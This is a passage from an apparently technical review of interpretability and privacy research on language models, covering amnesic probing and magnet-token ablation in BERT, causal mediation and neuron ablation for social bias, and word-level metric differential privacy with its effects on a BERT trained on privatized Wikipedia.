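Removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. This is good evidence that the word-prediction layer depends on something closely tied to part of speech. The evidence for dependency labels is much weaker, although removing them caused the largest drop, 87 points. Removing them deleted 738 directions from BERT-base's 768-dimensional hidden states, and deleting 738 random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points, so only about five points of the drop are specific to dependency labels.

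Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them at the top. This experiment can't test that explanation, because they intervened just before the word-prediction layer, after the earlier layers had run. They also found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing a property hurt word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the contrast between phrase boundaries and fine part-of-speech tags shows that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

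BERT's training task hides the words it must predict, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with masked words, where normal accuracy was about 57%. Removing coarse tags lowered accuracy to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for removing random directions. Removing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, whereas it had raised accuracy slightly without masking. For dependency labels, the procedure called for deleting 820 directions, more than the hidden states have, which left nothing useful. Random deletion gave the same accuracy, 4.67%, so this result doesn't show whether BERT uses dependency labels to fill in masked words.

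### What else the removal destroys

Grammatical properties are correlated with other properties. In English, for example, subjects usually come early in a sentence, so deleting the directions that identify subjects may also delete information about position. Deleting random directions as a control doesn't address this, because random directions aren't correlated with position in the same way.

Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control. After removing a property, they gave the correct label back as an extra input and retrained the last part of the model. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label can account for the damage. With visible words, accuracy returned to 97.3% for coarse tags and 92.7% for fine ones, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels. Supplying labels without removing anything raised accuracy three to four points above the original 94%, so a full recovery would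 reach 97% to 98%. Only coarse tags reached that range. The much lower result for dependency labels shows that removing them also destroyed other information.

A recovery in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct label may give the model information it didn't have before. For masked words, returning the fine-grained tags raised accuracy from 6.0% to 59.5%, above the original 57.0%. A probe could predict those tags from the intact hidden states only 78% of the time, so the correct tags were partly new information and could have compensated for the loss of unrelated information.

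Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, raise the same objection to repeated projection, which they say tends to remove correlated information, with no guarantee of how far the damage extends. Erasure methods developed after repeated projection reduce the damage by deleting much less. Making the average hidden state the same for every label is enough to defeat every linear probe. The averages for k labels differ along at most k − 1 directions, so erasing 41 dependency labels requires deleting at most 40 directions, not 738. LEACE (2023) does this in one step while changing the hidden states as little as possible.

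Even the smallest erasure can't fully separate properties that occur together. If the average hidden states of subjects and objects differ partly because of position, making the averages equal also removes that part of the information about position. A nonlinear probe may still distinguish subjects from objects, because two groups of hidden states can have the same average and differ in other ways.

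### Removing "magnetic" tokens

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), whose study supports the claim that BERT handles syntax before meaning, remove whole tokens instead of directions. They call a token a magnet if its direction predicts the lengths of the other tokens' vectors. For each token in a text, they measure its cosine similarity to every token's vector and fit a straight line to predict the vectors' lengths from these similarities. The magnet's strength is R², the share of the variation in length that the line explains. A magnet is attracting if vectors that point the same way as the token tend to be longer, and repelling if they tend to be shorter.

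In BERT and four other models, the repelling magnets in early layers were mostly function words such as "the" and "was". Liu, Srinivasan and Penn then fine-tuned BERT separately for part-of-speech tagging and for judging whether a text is positive or negative. They set the vectors of strong magnets (those with an R² above 0.5) to zero, targeting repelling magnets in the first three layers and attracting ones in the last three. As a baseline, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

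| Layer | Tagging, random tokens removed | Tagging, magnets removed | Sentiment, random tokens removed | Sentiment, magnets removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 6.8% | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 11.3% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| 3 | 85.8% | 42.7% | 89.6% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 91.7% | 85.1% |
| 11 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 91.0% | 76.3% |
| 12 | 92.9% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 69.6% |

The paper reports that tagging accuracy falls from 91% to below 10% when early layers are damaged, but it falls that far only at layer 1. The paper gives the undamaged model's accuracy as 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment. These two figures are probably swapped, because tagging accuracy is still 94.9% in several of the damaged runs.

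Zeroing a token erases the word BERT has to tag, so the missing words may explain part of the drop in accuracy. But removing the magnets must also have disrupted the tagging of words that were still there. The random baseline erases equally many words, and tagging accuracy is still 74% at layer 1. If magnet removal had affected only the tags of the erased words, BERT would have had to lose more than nine tenths of its tokens to score 6.8%, and it could hardly have scored 74% after losing as many random ones.

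However, many of the random tokens are nouns and verbs, while the early magnets are mostly function words and may include the special markers at the start and end of the input. Removing most of these words and markers at once could disrupt many tasks. A better baseline would remove function words that aren't magnets.

Early magnets also matter for sentiment. Removing them at layer 1 left accuracy at 61.1%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The tasks differ more clearly at layer 2, where tagging accuracy collapsed but sentiment accuracy was only three points below its random baseline.

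The late-layer results are less convincing. At layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy was identical to four decimal places whether the researchers removed magnets or random tokens. Zeroing a token so late should at least hurt the prediction of its own tag, so the tagging model most likely had few or no strong attracting magnets in those layers. If so, these results don't show that late layers are unimportant for syntax.

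In the sentiment model, the strong late magnets tended to be words such as "stunning" and "exceptional". Removing them deletes much of the evidence for the correct answer, and random tokens are a poor comparison because most carry no sentiment. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn recognise this problem in a third task, question answering, where they did not zero the answer tokens because a model can't find an answer that has been removed. They measured the geometry instead and found that answer tokens were more repelling than other tokens from layer 9 onward. This correlation doesn't show that the model uses the difference.

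### Causal mediation analysis

Amnesic probing removes a property from the entire hidden state. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through one component, such as a single neuron or an attention head (one of several units in a layer that each compute their own mix of information from other tokens). Medical researchers use the same framework to separate the ways a drug affects a patient's health, and Slobodkin and colleagues used it to separate the effect of a task from that of context length. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to gender bias in language models.

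Suppose a model completes "The nurse said that" with "he" or "she". Let y be the log of the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". Let x be the original sentence, x′ the same sentence with "man" in place of "nurse", and m(x) the activation of a chosen neuron when the model reads x. Three comparisons are possible:

- total effect = y(x′) − y(x)
- indirect effect = y(x, with the neuron set to m(x′)) − y(x)
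- direct effect = y(x′, with the neuron set to m(x)) − y(x)

To measure a neuron's indirect effect, researchers run the model on the text about the nurse but set the neuron to the value it would have had for the man. If y is −2 for the nurse and 3 for the man, the total effect is 5. If changing the neuron alone moves y from −2 to −1.5, the indirect effect is 0.5, a tenth of the total. The indirect effects of separate neurons don't have to add up to the total, because neurons can duplicate or counteract each other.

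A probe on this neuron could show only that its activation differs between "nurse" and "man", while the indirect effect also shows whether that difference changes the model's choice of pronoun. Replacing the activation with its value from another sentence is less disruptive than setting it to zero, since the neuron may rarely be at zero in ordinary text.

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, credit Vig and colleagues with tracing gender bias in GPT-2 to a small subset of neurons and attention heads. Vig and colleagues also report that some components work relatively independently and capture complementary aspects of the bias, so the effect of one component may not represent their combined effect.

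### Bias in different layers

Later researchers ranked components in other ways and found bias in different places. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) found most bias neurons in the top layers of three models. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) found peaks in bias at layers 0 and 4 of GPT-2 Small. Chandna and colleagues ranked the connections between components, and Martra and colleagues compared several measurement points inside each layer.

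| Study | Model | What gives a component a high score | Where high scores concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamboa and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | it makes the stereotypical answer more likely than the alternative | top two of 32 layers |
| D'Souza | GPT-2 Small | its activation is higher for stereotypical words than for others | layer 0 for attention, layer 4 for feed-forward networks |
| Chandna and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | changing its value changes the probability of positive or male words | layers 2 to 6 |
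| Chandna and colleagues | Llama 2 | the same | layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 |
| Martra and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | its activation changes when the prompt names another group | final layer or earlier layers, depending on the measurement point |

The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because two of the studies got different results for GPT-2 Small. Martra and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the choice of measure matters. They measured how much each neuron's average activation changed between paired prompts, such as "The old neighbor knocked on the door. The resident decided" and the same text with "young" in place of "old". In the models they studied, each neuron multiplies a gate value by a content value. When they measured the product, the signal was strongest in the final layer for all 30 combinations of model, language and type of bias. When they measured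 the gate or content value alone, the signal often peaked in a middle layer. For physical appearance in Llama 3.2 1B, the gate signal peaked at layer 4 of 16.

The score also doesn't correct for the overall size of the activations. If activations are generally larger in the final layer, almost any change of wording could produce a peak there. Comparing prompts about a red door and a blue door would show how much of the pattern is specific to social groups.

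Gamboa and colleagues used a measure that is tied to the output. The model fills the blank in a sentence such as "[blank] are always too sensitive about things", and the measure follows the gap between the probabilities of "Women" and "Men" as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value w in m steps:

score = (w / m) · Σₖ ∂[P(Women | kw/m) − P(Men | kw/m)] / ∂w, with k running from 1 to m.

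The sum approximates the gap with the neuron on minus the gap with the neuron off. Neurons in the top layers are closest to the choice of word, so they can score highly even if earlier layers formed the stereotype. The probes for described gender peaked in BERT's final layer, perhaps for a similar reason. But in Llama 3.1 8B, disability-bias neurons were noticeably more concentrated in early layers.

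D'Souza divided a neuron's activation for a stereotypical word by its activation for an anti-stereotypical word and for an unrelated word, then averaged the two ratios. Such a ratio becomes enormous when the denominator is close to zero, even if the neuron barely responds to anything. The largest was 707,766, while the median ratio for attention was about 1. The highest-scoring neurons were also only modestly concentrated in particular layers. Layer 0 had the most of the top 200 attention neurons, with 30, and layer 4 had the most of the top 200 feed-forward neurons, with 33. An even spread over twelve layers would give about 17 per layer. These counts may mostly reflect where small denominators are common.

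Chandna and colleagues replaced the values on connections with values from a neutral prompt. For "Afghan people are so", the neutral prompt was "Emirati people are so", because they had found no bias in the models' completions about Emiratis. To avoid testing every connection separately, they used a fast approximation. Their preferred metric adds up the probability of positive words, or of male words in the gender experiments, among the ten most likely next words. A connection that helps the model produce such words can therefore score highly even if it doesn't carry a stereotype.

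Adding "As expected" to the start of the nationality prompts changed most of the important connections, although those for gender overlapped substantially across two sentence frames. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare also changed the important connections, but not the bias itself. A layer identified with one set of prompts may therefore not apply to another, even in the same model.

### Does switching off these components reduce bias?

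If a ranking has found components that produce bias, switching them off should reduce the bias. D'Souza zeroed the highest-scoring neurons one at a time and measured how much less likely stereotypical words became. The average reduction was at most 0.03%, the largest was 0.71%, and between 41% and 51% of the removals made stereotypical words more likely. D'Souza concludes that individual neurons aren't the main source of stereotypes, so the peaks at layers 0 and 4 don't show where biased outputs come from.

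Gamboa and colleagues had more success. Their benchmark asks questions about two people when the text doesn't contain enough information for an answer, so "unknown" is the right choice. Its bias score is

s = (1 − accuracy) · (2 · share of biased answers − 1),

where the share counts only answers other than "unknown". Zeroing their top-ranked neurons lowered the score by 85% in Llama 3.1 8B, 26% in Olmo 3 7B and 22% in Gemma 3 4B. Neurons that they chose by a second method, based on how selectively each one activates for biased text, lowered it by 20%, 5% and 1%.

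Part of the 85% reduction may come from general damage to Llama. A model that answered at random would have a bias score of zero, and Llama's average accuracy on separate knowledge tests fell from 53.5% to 43.2% after the same intervention. Olmo lost only 1.5 points on those tests, so its 26% reduction is easier to attribute to a drop in bias. Gamboa and colleagues compared their two methods with each other, but testing random neurons from the same layers would show how much removing any neurons at the top of the network affects the score.

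Martra and colleagues found that zeroing neurons could raise or lower bias. They measured religious bias in Llama 3.2 1B on a scale where positive values mean stereotypical answers. Zeroing the five top-ranked neurons lowered the score from 5.3% to 3.7%, but zeroing 40 raised it to 6.7%. In the 3B model, zeroing five raised it from 6.0% to 6.7%, and zeroing 20 lowered it to 1.5%. They attribute this to the ranking, which is based on how strongly a neuron responds, not in which direction, and so mixes neurons that increase bias with neurons that suppress it. The changes could also be noise, and none of the experiments they list zeroed random neurons for comparison.

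The 1B model kept an average of 99.5% of its original general performance across four experiments that removed at most 20 of 131,072 neurons. Martra and colleagues infer that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits, but removing so few neurons might leave general ability intact whichever ones were chosen.

Chandna and colleagues found more overlap between the connections that contribute to bias and those used for other language tasks. Changing 400 connections in GPT-2 Small reduced one measure of nationality bias by 36%, but performance fell by 23% on judging whether sentences are grammatical and by 20% on recognising names. For gender bias, a 22% reduction came with losses of only 0.7% and 2.7% on the same tasks. The loss in performance thus depends on the type of bias as well as the number of components changed.

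### Encoded but not expressed

A model can encode gender without that information affecting a particular output. Van Koevering and Field's probe on Llama 3.2 3B identified the gender of the sign-off name in a writing request with 71.7% accuracy at layer 5. They also found that the name had no significant effect on the length, vocabulary or reading difficulty of the replies.

The style of the request affected the replies. Job applications averaged about 34 on a readability scale, where higher means easier, after requests in a style that linguists associate with women, and about 31 after requests in a style they associate with men. Changing the name moved these averages by less than one point. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the network encodes the name's gender but doesn't use it to generate the reply.

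That conclusion depends on the two measurements describing the same model, and they probably don't. The probe used Llama 3.2 3B, but according to a note in the paper, results outside the main comparison of four models come from GPT-4 unless stated otherwise, which would include the test of names. A model could also treat men and women differently in ways that don't affect length or readability, such as praising different qualities in a job application. And the probe may have learned to recognise names, since there were only ten for each gender and they recurred throughout the data.

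To study style, Van Koevering and Field replaced Llama's activations for a request in the women-associated style with those for its men-associated version, one layer at a time, and measured how much the next-word predictions changed. The change was largest in layers 0 to 7 and declined slowly after that. However, the two versions differed in many words, so the replacement would change the predictions even if style didn't matter. Repeating the test with two differently worded requests in the same style would provide a useful baseline.

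Adding a moderate amount of the probe's style direction to the hidden states at layer 5 while Llama was writing produced more hedging, as expected. This suggests that the direction can influence the output. But subtracting the same amount caused formatting errors, and doubling the amount either way produced gibberish. The direction is evidently entangled with information that Llama needs to write coherently.

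D'Souza measured encoded and expressed stereotypes in the same models. D'Souza trained a small neural network as a probe to tell stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences using the outputs of attention heads. Its accuracy was 73% for GPT-2 Small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza then ranked the neurons by Shapley value, each neuron's average contribution to the probe's accuracy when neurons are added in random order. Removing about 5% of the neurons lowered the probe's accuracy to chance. When D'Souza zeroed the top-ranked neurons while the models processed text, the share of cases in which they preferred the stereotypical sentence barely changed, from 56.0% to 55.9% in GPT-2 and from 58.2% to 57.7% in Llama.

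The probe may have relied largely on single words. Many of the sentence pairs differ in one word, such as "dirty" or "clean", and a probe on GPT-2's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, also reached 73%. A neuron that helps a probe detect "dirty" doesn't necessarily affect the probability the model assigns to that word after a particular group's name.

Another explanation from D'Souza is that many neurons carry the same stereotype, so the signal remains when some of them are zeroed. Information from the input vectors can also bypass the zeroed neurons, because layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Amnesic probing would test this explanation by deleting the stereotype's direction from the hidden state, which removes the signal along that direction whichever neurons put it there.

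## Models trained on text with privacy noise

To protect a text's writers, its owner can replace many of the words at random before anyone trains a model on it. In 2023, researchers compared a BERT trained on such noisy text with one trained on clean text. Probes could still read most properties of single words from the model trained on noisy text, but did clearly worse on relations between words. The study had no model trained on equally noisy text made without the privacy method, so the damage may come from noise in general. The noise also protects writers less than its formal guarantee might suggest.

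### Replacing words at random

Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known method of word-level privatization in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*. It relies on an existing set of context-free word vectors, such as GloVe, in which words with similar meanings tend to be close together. The program treats each word w in a text separately:

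1. It looks up the word's vector, φ(w).
2. It draws a random noise vector z, with a probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of z.
3. It outputs the word whose vector is nearest to φ(w) + z.

Suppose that, in two dimensions, "authority" is at (1.0, 2.0) and the noise is (0.7, −0.4). The noisy point is (1.7, 1.6). If "recommendation" is at (1.8, 1.5), it is 0.14 away from that point, while "authority" is 0.81 away, so the program outputs "recommendation". With less noise, "authority" would still be the nearest word and stay in the text.

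*Disentangling the Linguistic Competence of Privacy-Preserving BERT* (Arnold, Kemmerzell and Schreiner, 2023) is the main study of a model trained on text with privacy noise. It includes a sample from Wikipedia privatized at ε = 10. The original sentence defines anarchism as a political philosophy and movement. The privatized version begins "syndicalism situated a political pedagogy but movement that", and 15 of its 22 tokens differ from the original. Some replacements are close in meaning, such as "punitive" for "coercive". Others break the grammar, such as "mobility" for "involuntary" and "outset" for the final full stop. The program draws new noise for each token, so "and" became "but" in one place and "18" in another.

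### A guarantee that depends on distance

Let M(w) be the random output for the word w, and let d(w, w′) be the distance between the vectors of w and another word, w′. For every possible output v,

Pr[M(w) = v] ≤ exp(ε · d(w, w′)) · Pr[M(w′) = v].

This guarantee is called metric differential privacy, and its proof uses the triangle inequality. The distances from any noisy point to φ(w) and to φ(w′) differ by at most d(w, w′). The noise density falls by a factor of exp(ε) for each unit of distance, so the density at that point when the program starts from w is at most exp(ε · d(w, w′)) times the density when it starts from w′. The program outputs v whenever the noisy point is nearer to v than to any other word, so adding up the densities over that region gives the same bound for the probability of outputting v.

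At ε = 10, two words that are 0.5 apart have a bound of e⁵, or about 148. An observer who thought the two words equally likely before seeing the output could be at most 99.3% sure afterwards (148/149). For words that are 2 apart, the bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which hardly limits the observer. The guarantee limits how well an observer can tell a word from its near neighbours, but gives little protection against telling it from distant words. Feyisetan and colleagues chose this deliberately. Ordinary local differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's data before collection, applies the same bound to every pair of words. With a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words, the output would preserve very little of the original meaning.

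For this reason, ε = 10 here means something different from ε = 10 in DP-SGD, where ε limits how much one training example can affect the finished model. Feyisetan and colleagues state that their ε is generally not comparable with the standard one, and that its meaning changes with the set of word vectors. Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, also found no formal way to compare metric methods with DP-SGD. They suggest measuring how well an attacker can reconstruct the training text under each method.

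The size of the noise depends on both ε and the number of dimensions, n. There is much more space far from a point than close to it, so long noise vectors are common even though the density is highest at zero. The noise length follows a Gamma distribution with a mean of n/ε. *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2024) tested the method with three sizes of GloVe vectors. The table gives the results at ε = 10.

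| Dimensions | Mean noise length | Words changed in film reviews | Words changed in news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 33.5% | 23.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 47.1% | 35.3% |
| 300 | 30 | 78.8% | 69.2% |

The same ε can leave most of a text intact or replace most of it, depending on the word vectors. Feyisetan and colleagues recommend choosing ε separately for each set of vectors by checking how often words stay unchanged and how many different replacements they get. They ran the program 1,000 times on each word, using 50-dimensional GloVe vectors and ε = 5. Every word produced at least 300 different outputs, and none stayed unchanged more than 500 times.

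Arnold and colleagues don't give the dimension of their word vectors. In their sample sentence, 68% of the tokens changed, which is closer to the results for 300 dimensions than for 50. But one sentence is weak evidence, and they may have used vectors other than GloVe.

### Longer texts

The guarantee weakens as texts get longer, because the distance between two texts is the sum of the distances between their words at each position. If two 22-word texts differ by 0.5 at every position, the total distance is 11 and the bound at ε = 10 is e¹¹⁰.

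Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, argue that the metric hides this growth. They compare "Today I feel great" with "I feel great today", which differ only in where the writer puts the time expression. Adding "and will get a coffee" to both versions reveals nothing more about this habit but increases the distance, because every word after the first is one position out of line. The bound becomes looser while ε stays the same. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) likewise notes that comparisons between word-level methods are unreliable unless the budgets for whole documents are equal.

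Mattern and colleagues also point out that the output always has as many words as the input. An observer can therefore rule out every original of a different length, and the formal guarantee covers only texts of equal length.

### A BERT trained on privatized Wikipedia

Arnold and colleagues trained two BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, one on the original text and the other on text privatized at ε = 10. The training was otherwise identical.

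The private model was much worse at predicting words, with a perplexity of 61.45 compared with 6.82 for the clean model. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Some of this gap may have little to do with the private model's abilities. The figures come from the models' learning curves, so each model was probably predicting words in the kind of text it was trained on. If so, the private model had to guess random replacements, which even a perfect model of English couldn't have predicted well.

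Arnold and colleagues compared the hidden states themselves using representational similarity analysis (RSA). Two separately trained models don't use their dimensions in the same way, so comparing their vectors number by number would be meaningless. RSA instead compares which sentences are close together in each model. For 5,000 sentences, they calculated the cosine distance between every pair of sentence vectors in one model, about 12.5 million distances. They did the same in the other model and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which compares only the rank order of the distances.

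For example, suppose the distances between sentences A, B and C in one model are 0.2 for A and B, 0.7 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C. In another model, they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. A and B are closest together in both models, but the pair furthest apart differs, so the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.5.

Two BERT models trained on text without privacy noise, from different starting weights, had an average similarity of 0.91 under representational similarity analysis (RSA). The average similarity between the models trained with and without noise was 0.76, falling from 0.90 in the input vectors to 0.68 in the contextual layers. Arnold and colleagues concluded that the model trained with noise fails to capture information from context.

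The decline shows that the two models process context differently, but RSA can't show which information is missing, or whether the private model has lost information or just rearranged it. The high similarity at the input, 0.90, may reflect shared words more than similar learning. Sentences that share many words will have similar averages of input vectors in almost any model, even one whose vectors are random.

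### Words and the relations between them

Arnold and colleagues then used probes to look for the missing information. They predicted surface properties from averaged sentence vectors, and tested for grammar and meaning with edge probes and structural probes. The table shows how much lower or higher the private model scored, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Property | What the probe predicts | Change |
|---|---|---|
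| Word content | whether a given word is in the sentence | +0.023 |
| Constituents | the type of a phrase | −0.019 |
| Entity types | whether a name is a person, place and so on | −0.023 |
| Part of speech | noun, verb and so on | −0.025 |
| Word order | which of two words comes first | −0.041 |
| Parse tree | which words are linked | −0.070 |
| Dependencies | the grammatical relation between two words | −0.075 |
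| Semantic roles | who did what to whom | −0.080 |
| Entity relations | how two things are related | −0.121 |
| Tree root | the main word of the sentence | −0.124 |
| Sentence length | one of five length ranges | −0.277 |

The private model's scores rose and fell across the layers much as the clean model's did. Arnold and colleagues took this as a sign that the usual order of linguistic properties survives. They concluded that the private model keeps basic properties of words but has trouble with relations that require context.

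The way the noise works makes this plausible. In the sample sentence, 32% of the tokens stayed the same. If each word independently has a 32% chance of staying the same, both words in a pair survive about 10% of the time. In the resulting training text, a word will often appear without the verb or object that normally goes with it. Word classes are more robust because a word's nearest neighbours often share its class. Mattern and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 words with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors and found that the word class changed for 7.8% of them at ε = 10 and for 17.3% at ε = 8. They counted a change only if the old and new words had no possible class in common, so the true rates are probably higher.

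But a small drop may also mean there was little to lose. In the original edge-probing study by Tenney and colleagues, context added much less for entities than for dependencies, semantic roles or entity relations. In all four cases, the private model's losses equal 46% to 51% of those gains. This comparison is rough, since the gains come from BERT-large and a different experiment. Still, it suggests that the private model may have lost a similar share of the contextual information about names and about relations, and that recognizing names depends less on context.

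Two results don't fit a division between words and relations. Constituents gained 18 points from context in the earlier study, yet the private model lost only 1.9 points on them. Sentence length, which had by far the largest drop, isn't a relation between words. The noise doesn't change the number of words in a text, so the training data still contained this information. The model might have learned to rely less on position when the surrounding words were unreliable, but that would make the small drop on the word-order probe surprising.

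The choice of test sentences could also affect the results. Arnold and colleagues took the sentences for the surface probes from the training set. If the private model's sentences came from the privatized text, any differences on the length, content and order probes could reflect the text as well as the model.

### Similar attention heads

Arnold and colleagues suspected that the private model's attention heads might be less able to pick out certain linguistic properties. They recorded where each head attended in 1,000 sentences and measured how much the heads differed from one another. They plotted the heads as points, with similar heads close together.

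The points overlapped more in the private model, especially in the later layers. Arnold and colleagues inferred that privatization increases redundancy, which earlier research had found among BERT's attention heads. They suggested that the added redundancy could help explain the private model's poor word prediction, since other researchers had improved a model's performance by encouraging its heads to behave differently from one another.

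One possible cause is that noisy text gives a model fewer reliable patterns to learn, so more of its heads learn the same ones. But the evidence for increased redundancy is a visual comparison of plots, which doesn't measure the size of the increase. Heads with similar attention patterns can also pass on different information, because each head transforms the vectors differently. Removing heads from both models would be a better test, because the private model should lose less performance if more of its heads are redundant.

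### Privacy or just noise?

Arnold and colleagues tested only one privacy budget, so they can't show whether the damage grows steadily as ε falls or whether some properties disappear suddenly. The differences of about 0.02 for parts of speech, entity types and constituents may be no larger than the variation between two clean models. Arnold and colleagues had clean models with different starting weights for the RSA baseline, but they don't report how much the probes' scores varied among them.

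The study also has no control tasks. Cao and colleagues' comparison with random layers showed that a good part-of-speech score is weak evidence that a model learned to use context, so conditional probing would help here. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge the debate over what probes show and caution that probing may not be the right way to compare models trained on text with and without privacy noise.

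The most important missing comparison is with a model trained on text that is equally noisy but not private. Researchers could replace the same share of words using a fixed list, so that "coercive" always becomes "punitive". Anyone with the list could reverse most of the changes, so the text would offer little privacy. Researchers could also replace words with random ones of the same class. If these models lost as much information about dependencies and semantic roles as models trained on private text, the cause would be the amount of noise, and a different privacy method that changed as many words would probably do similar damage.

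*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reports a related experiment without privacy noise, in which masked-word models were trained on sentences shuffled to various degrees. It concludes that the models' success on later tasks comes mostly from statistics about which words occur together, with little need for the steps of a classical NLP pipeline. Because word-level privatization changes the words in place instead of reordering them, privatized text loses more of these statistics than shuffled text does. This could explain why word prediction suffered so much.

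### Authors are still identifiable

Whether the damage is worthwhile depends on how much the noise protects privacy. Mattern and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 film reviews by ten prolific IMDb users. They trained BERT classifiers to identify each review's author and to tell positive reviews from negative ones, then measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They trained one author classifier on the original reviews and another on privatized reviews, which an attacker who knows the method could easily produce.

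| Reviews | Author, classifier trained on originals | Author, classifier trained on privatized text | Sentiment, classifier trained on privatized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| ε = 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| ε = 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| ε = 8 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

At ε = 10, the noise seems to hide authors well from the classifier trained on original reviews. But an author classifier trained on privatized reviews keeps 92% of the original score, while the sentiment classifier keeps only 73%. The noise here removes more of the useful sentiment information than of the author information it is supposed to hide. On Yelp reviews the gap is smaller, at 78% for authors and 67% for sentiment.

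Mattern and colleagues attribute this to the method's inability to shorten a sentence, move a phrase or split a clause, which leaves a writer's habits of sentence structure visible. The result may overstate the danger to most people, because the attacker had about a thousand reviews from each author and had to choose among only ten authors. These experiments also used 50-dimensional vectors, and the same ε would add more noise to 300-dimensional vectors. The privacy of Arnold and colleagues' training text is therefore uncertain too.

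Mattern and colleagues instead trained GPT-2 to paraphrase whole sentences. The privacy noise comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. On the film reviews, author identification scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.66, even for a classifier trained on the paraphrases, while sentiment scores were 0.40 to 0.43. Word-level noise at ε = 8 preserved slightly less sentiment information (0.37) and left authors easier to identify (0.79). The total privacy budget for a paraphrase still grows with its length, but the paraphrase can have a different number of words from the original.

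### The geometry of privatized text

Arnold (2025), in *Inspecting the Representation Manifold of Differentially-Private Text*, compared word-level noise with paraphrasing as ways to privatize text. The study passed the privatized sentences through an ordinary BERT, so it measures how privatization changes a text's hidden states when the model is unchanged.

Its measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points. A sheet of paper in a room has an intrinsic dimension of two, even if curved, because two numbers locate any point on it. Similarly, the vectors for the words in a text may occupy only a few of BERT's 768 dimensions. Arnold estimated how many by dividing each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, half of these ratios exceed 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two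 dimensions and 1.07 in ten. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

The baseline was the difference in intrinsic dimension between sentences and their human paraphrases, which was only about 0.12. Arnold privatized the sentences with privacy budgets from 10 to 100, three times at each budget. Word-level noise caused the largest shifts, raising the intrinsic dimension greatly. Paraphrasing methods consistently stayed closer to the baseline, and the closest was one that masks words and replaces them using RoBERTa.

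Arnold suggests that errors accumulate when a model writes from left to right, because each odd word influences the ones that follow. The masking method uses the context on both sides of each word, so one poor choice is less likely to make the rest of the sentence worse. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, since the methods use different language models with different training.

Randomness can raise intrinsic dimension even without a privacy method. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) reports that the intrinsic dimension of text variations written by GPT-2 grew with the temperature. For Llama 3.2 1B, it ranged from 4 to 32 over temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4. These numbers aren't comparable with Arnold's, because each point was a whole text rather than a word. But the trend suggests that equally random, non-private replacements would also distort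 the geometry.

A text can lose its meaning and still have a normal intrinsic dimension. One of Arnold's examples is a news sentence in which a man accuses his brother of distorting his evidence. At ε = 25, word-level noise turned the end into "deliberately discolored muse evidence" but kept the accusation against the brother. At ε = 100, a paraphrase by a Llama model began "The witness had said his wife had left him", which is fluent but has almost nothing to do with the original. The equal privacy budgets in the main comparison are also misleading, because only the word-level ε depends on distance.

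Paraphrasing has its own effects on grammar and style. In *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, Arnold (2026) measured 67 linguistic features in 9,691 web documents before and after private rewriting. He excluded word-level methods because their output was too disjointed to analyze style meaningfully. Both rewriting methods reduced personal pronouns, direct questions, and references to time and place. They also changed how clauses were connected. The GPT-2 paraphraser used fewer clauses with "because" or "although" and up to about 2.5 times as many with words such as "since" and "whereas".

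This study varied the privacy budget from 10 to 250, which helps separate the effects of the noise and the rewriting model. With the masking method, the style moved closer to the original as the noise decreased. With the GPT-2 paraphraser, the style stopped moving closer and remained clearly different even at the largest budget. Arnold attributes the remaining difference to the narrow range of styles in the paraphraser's training data. A language model trained on the paraphraser's output would therefore learn from altered grammar even if the privacy noise were close to zero.

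## Privacy noise in training, and what it does to bias

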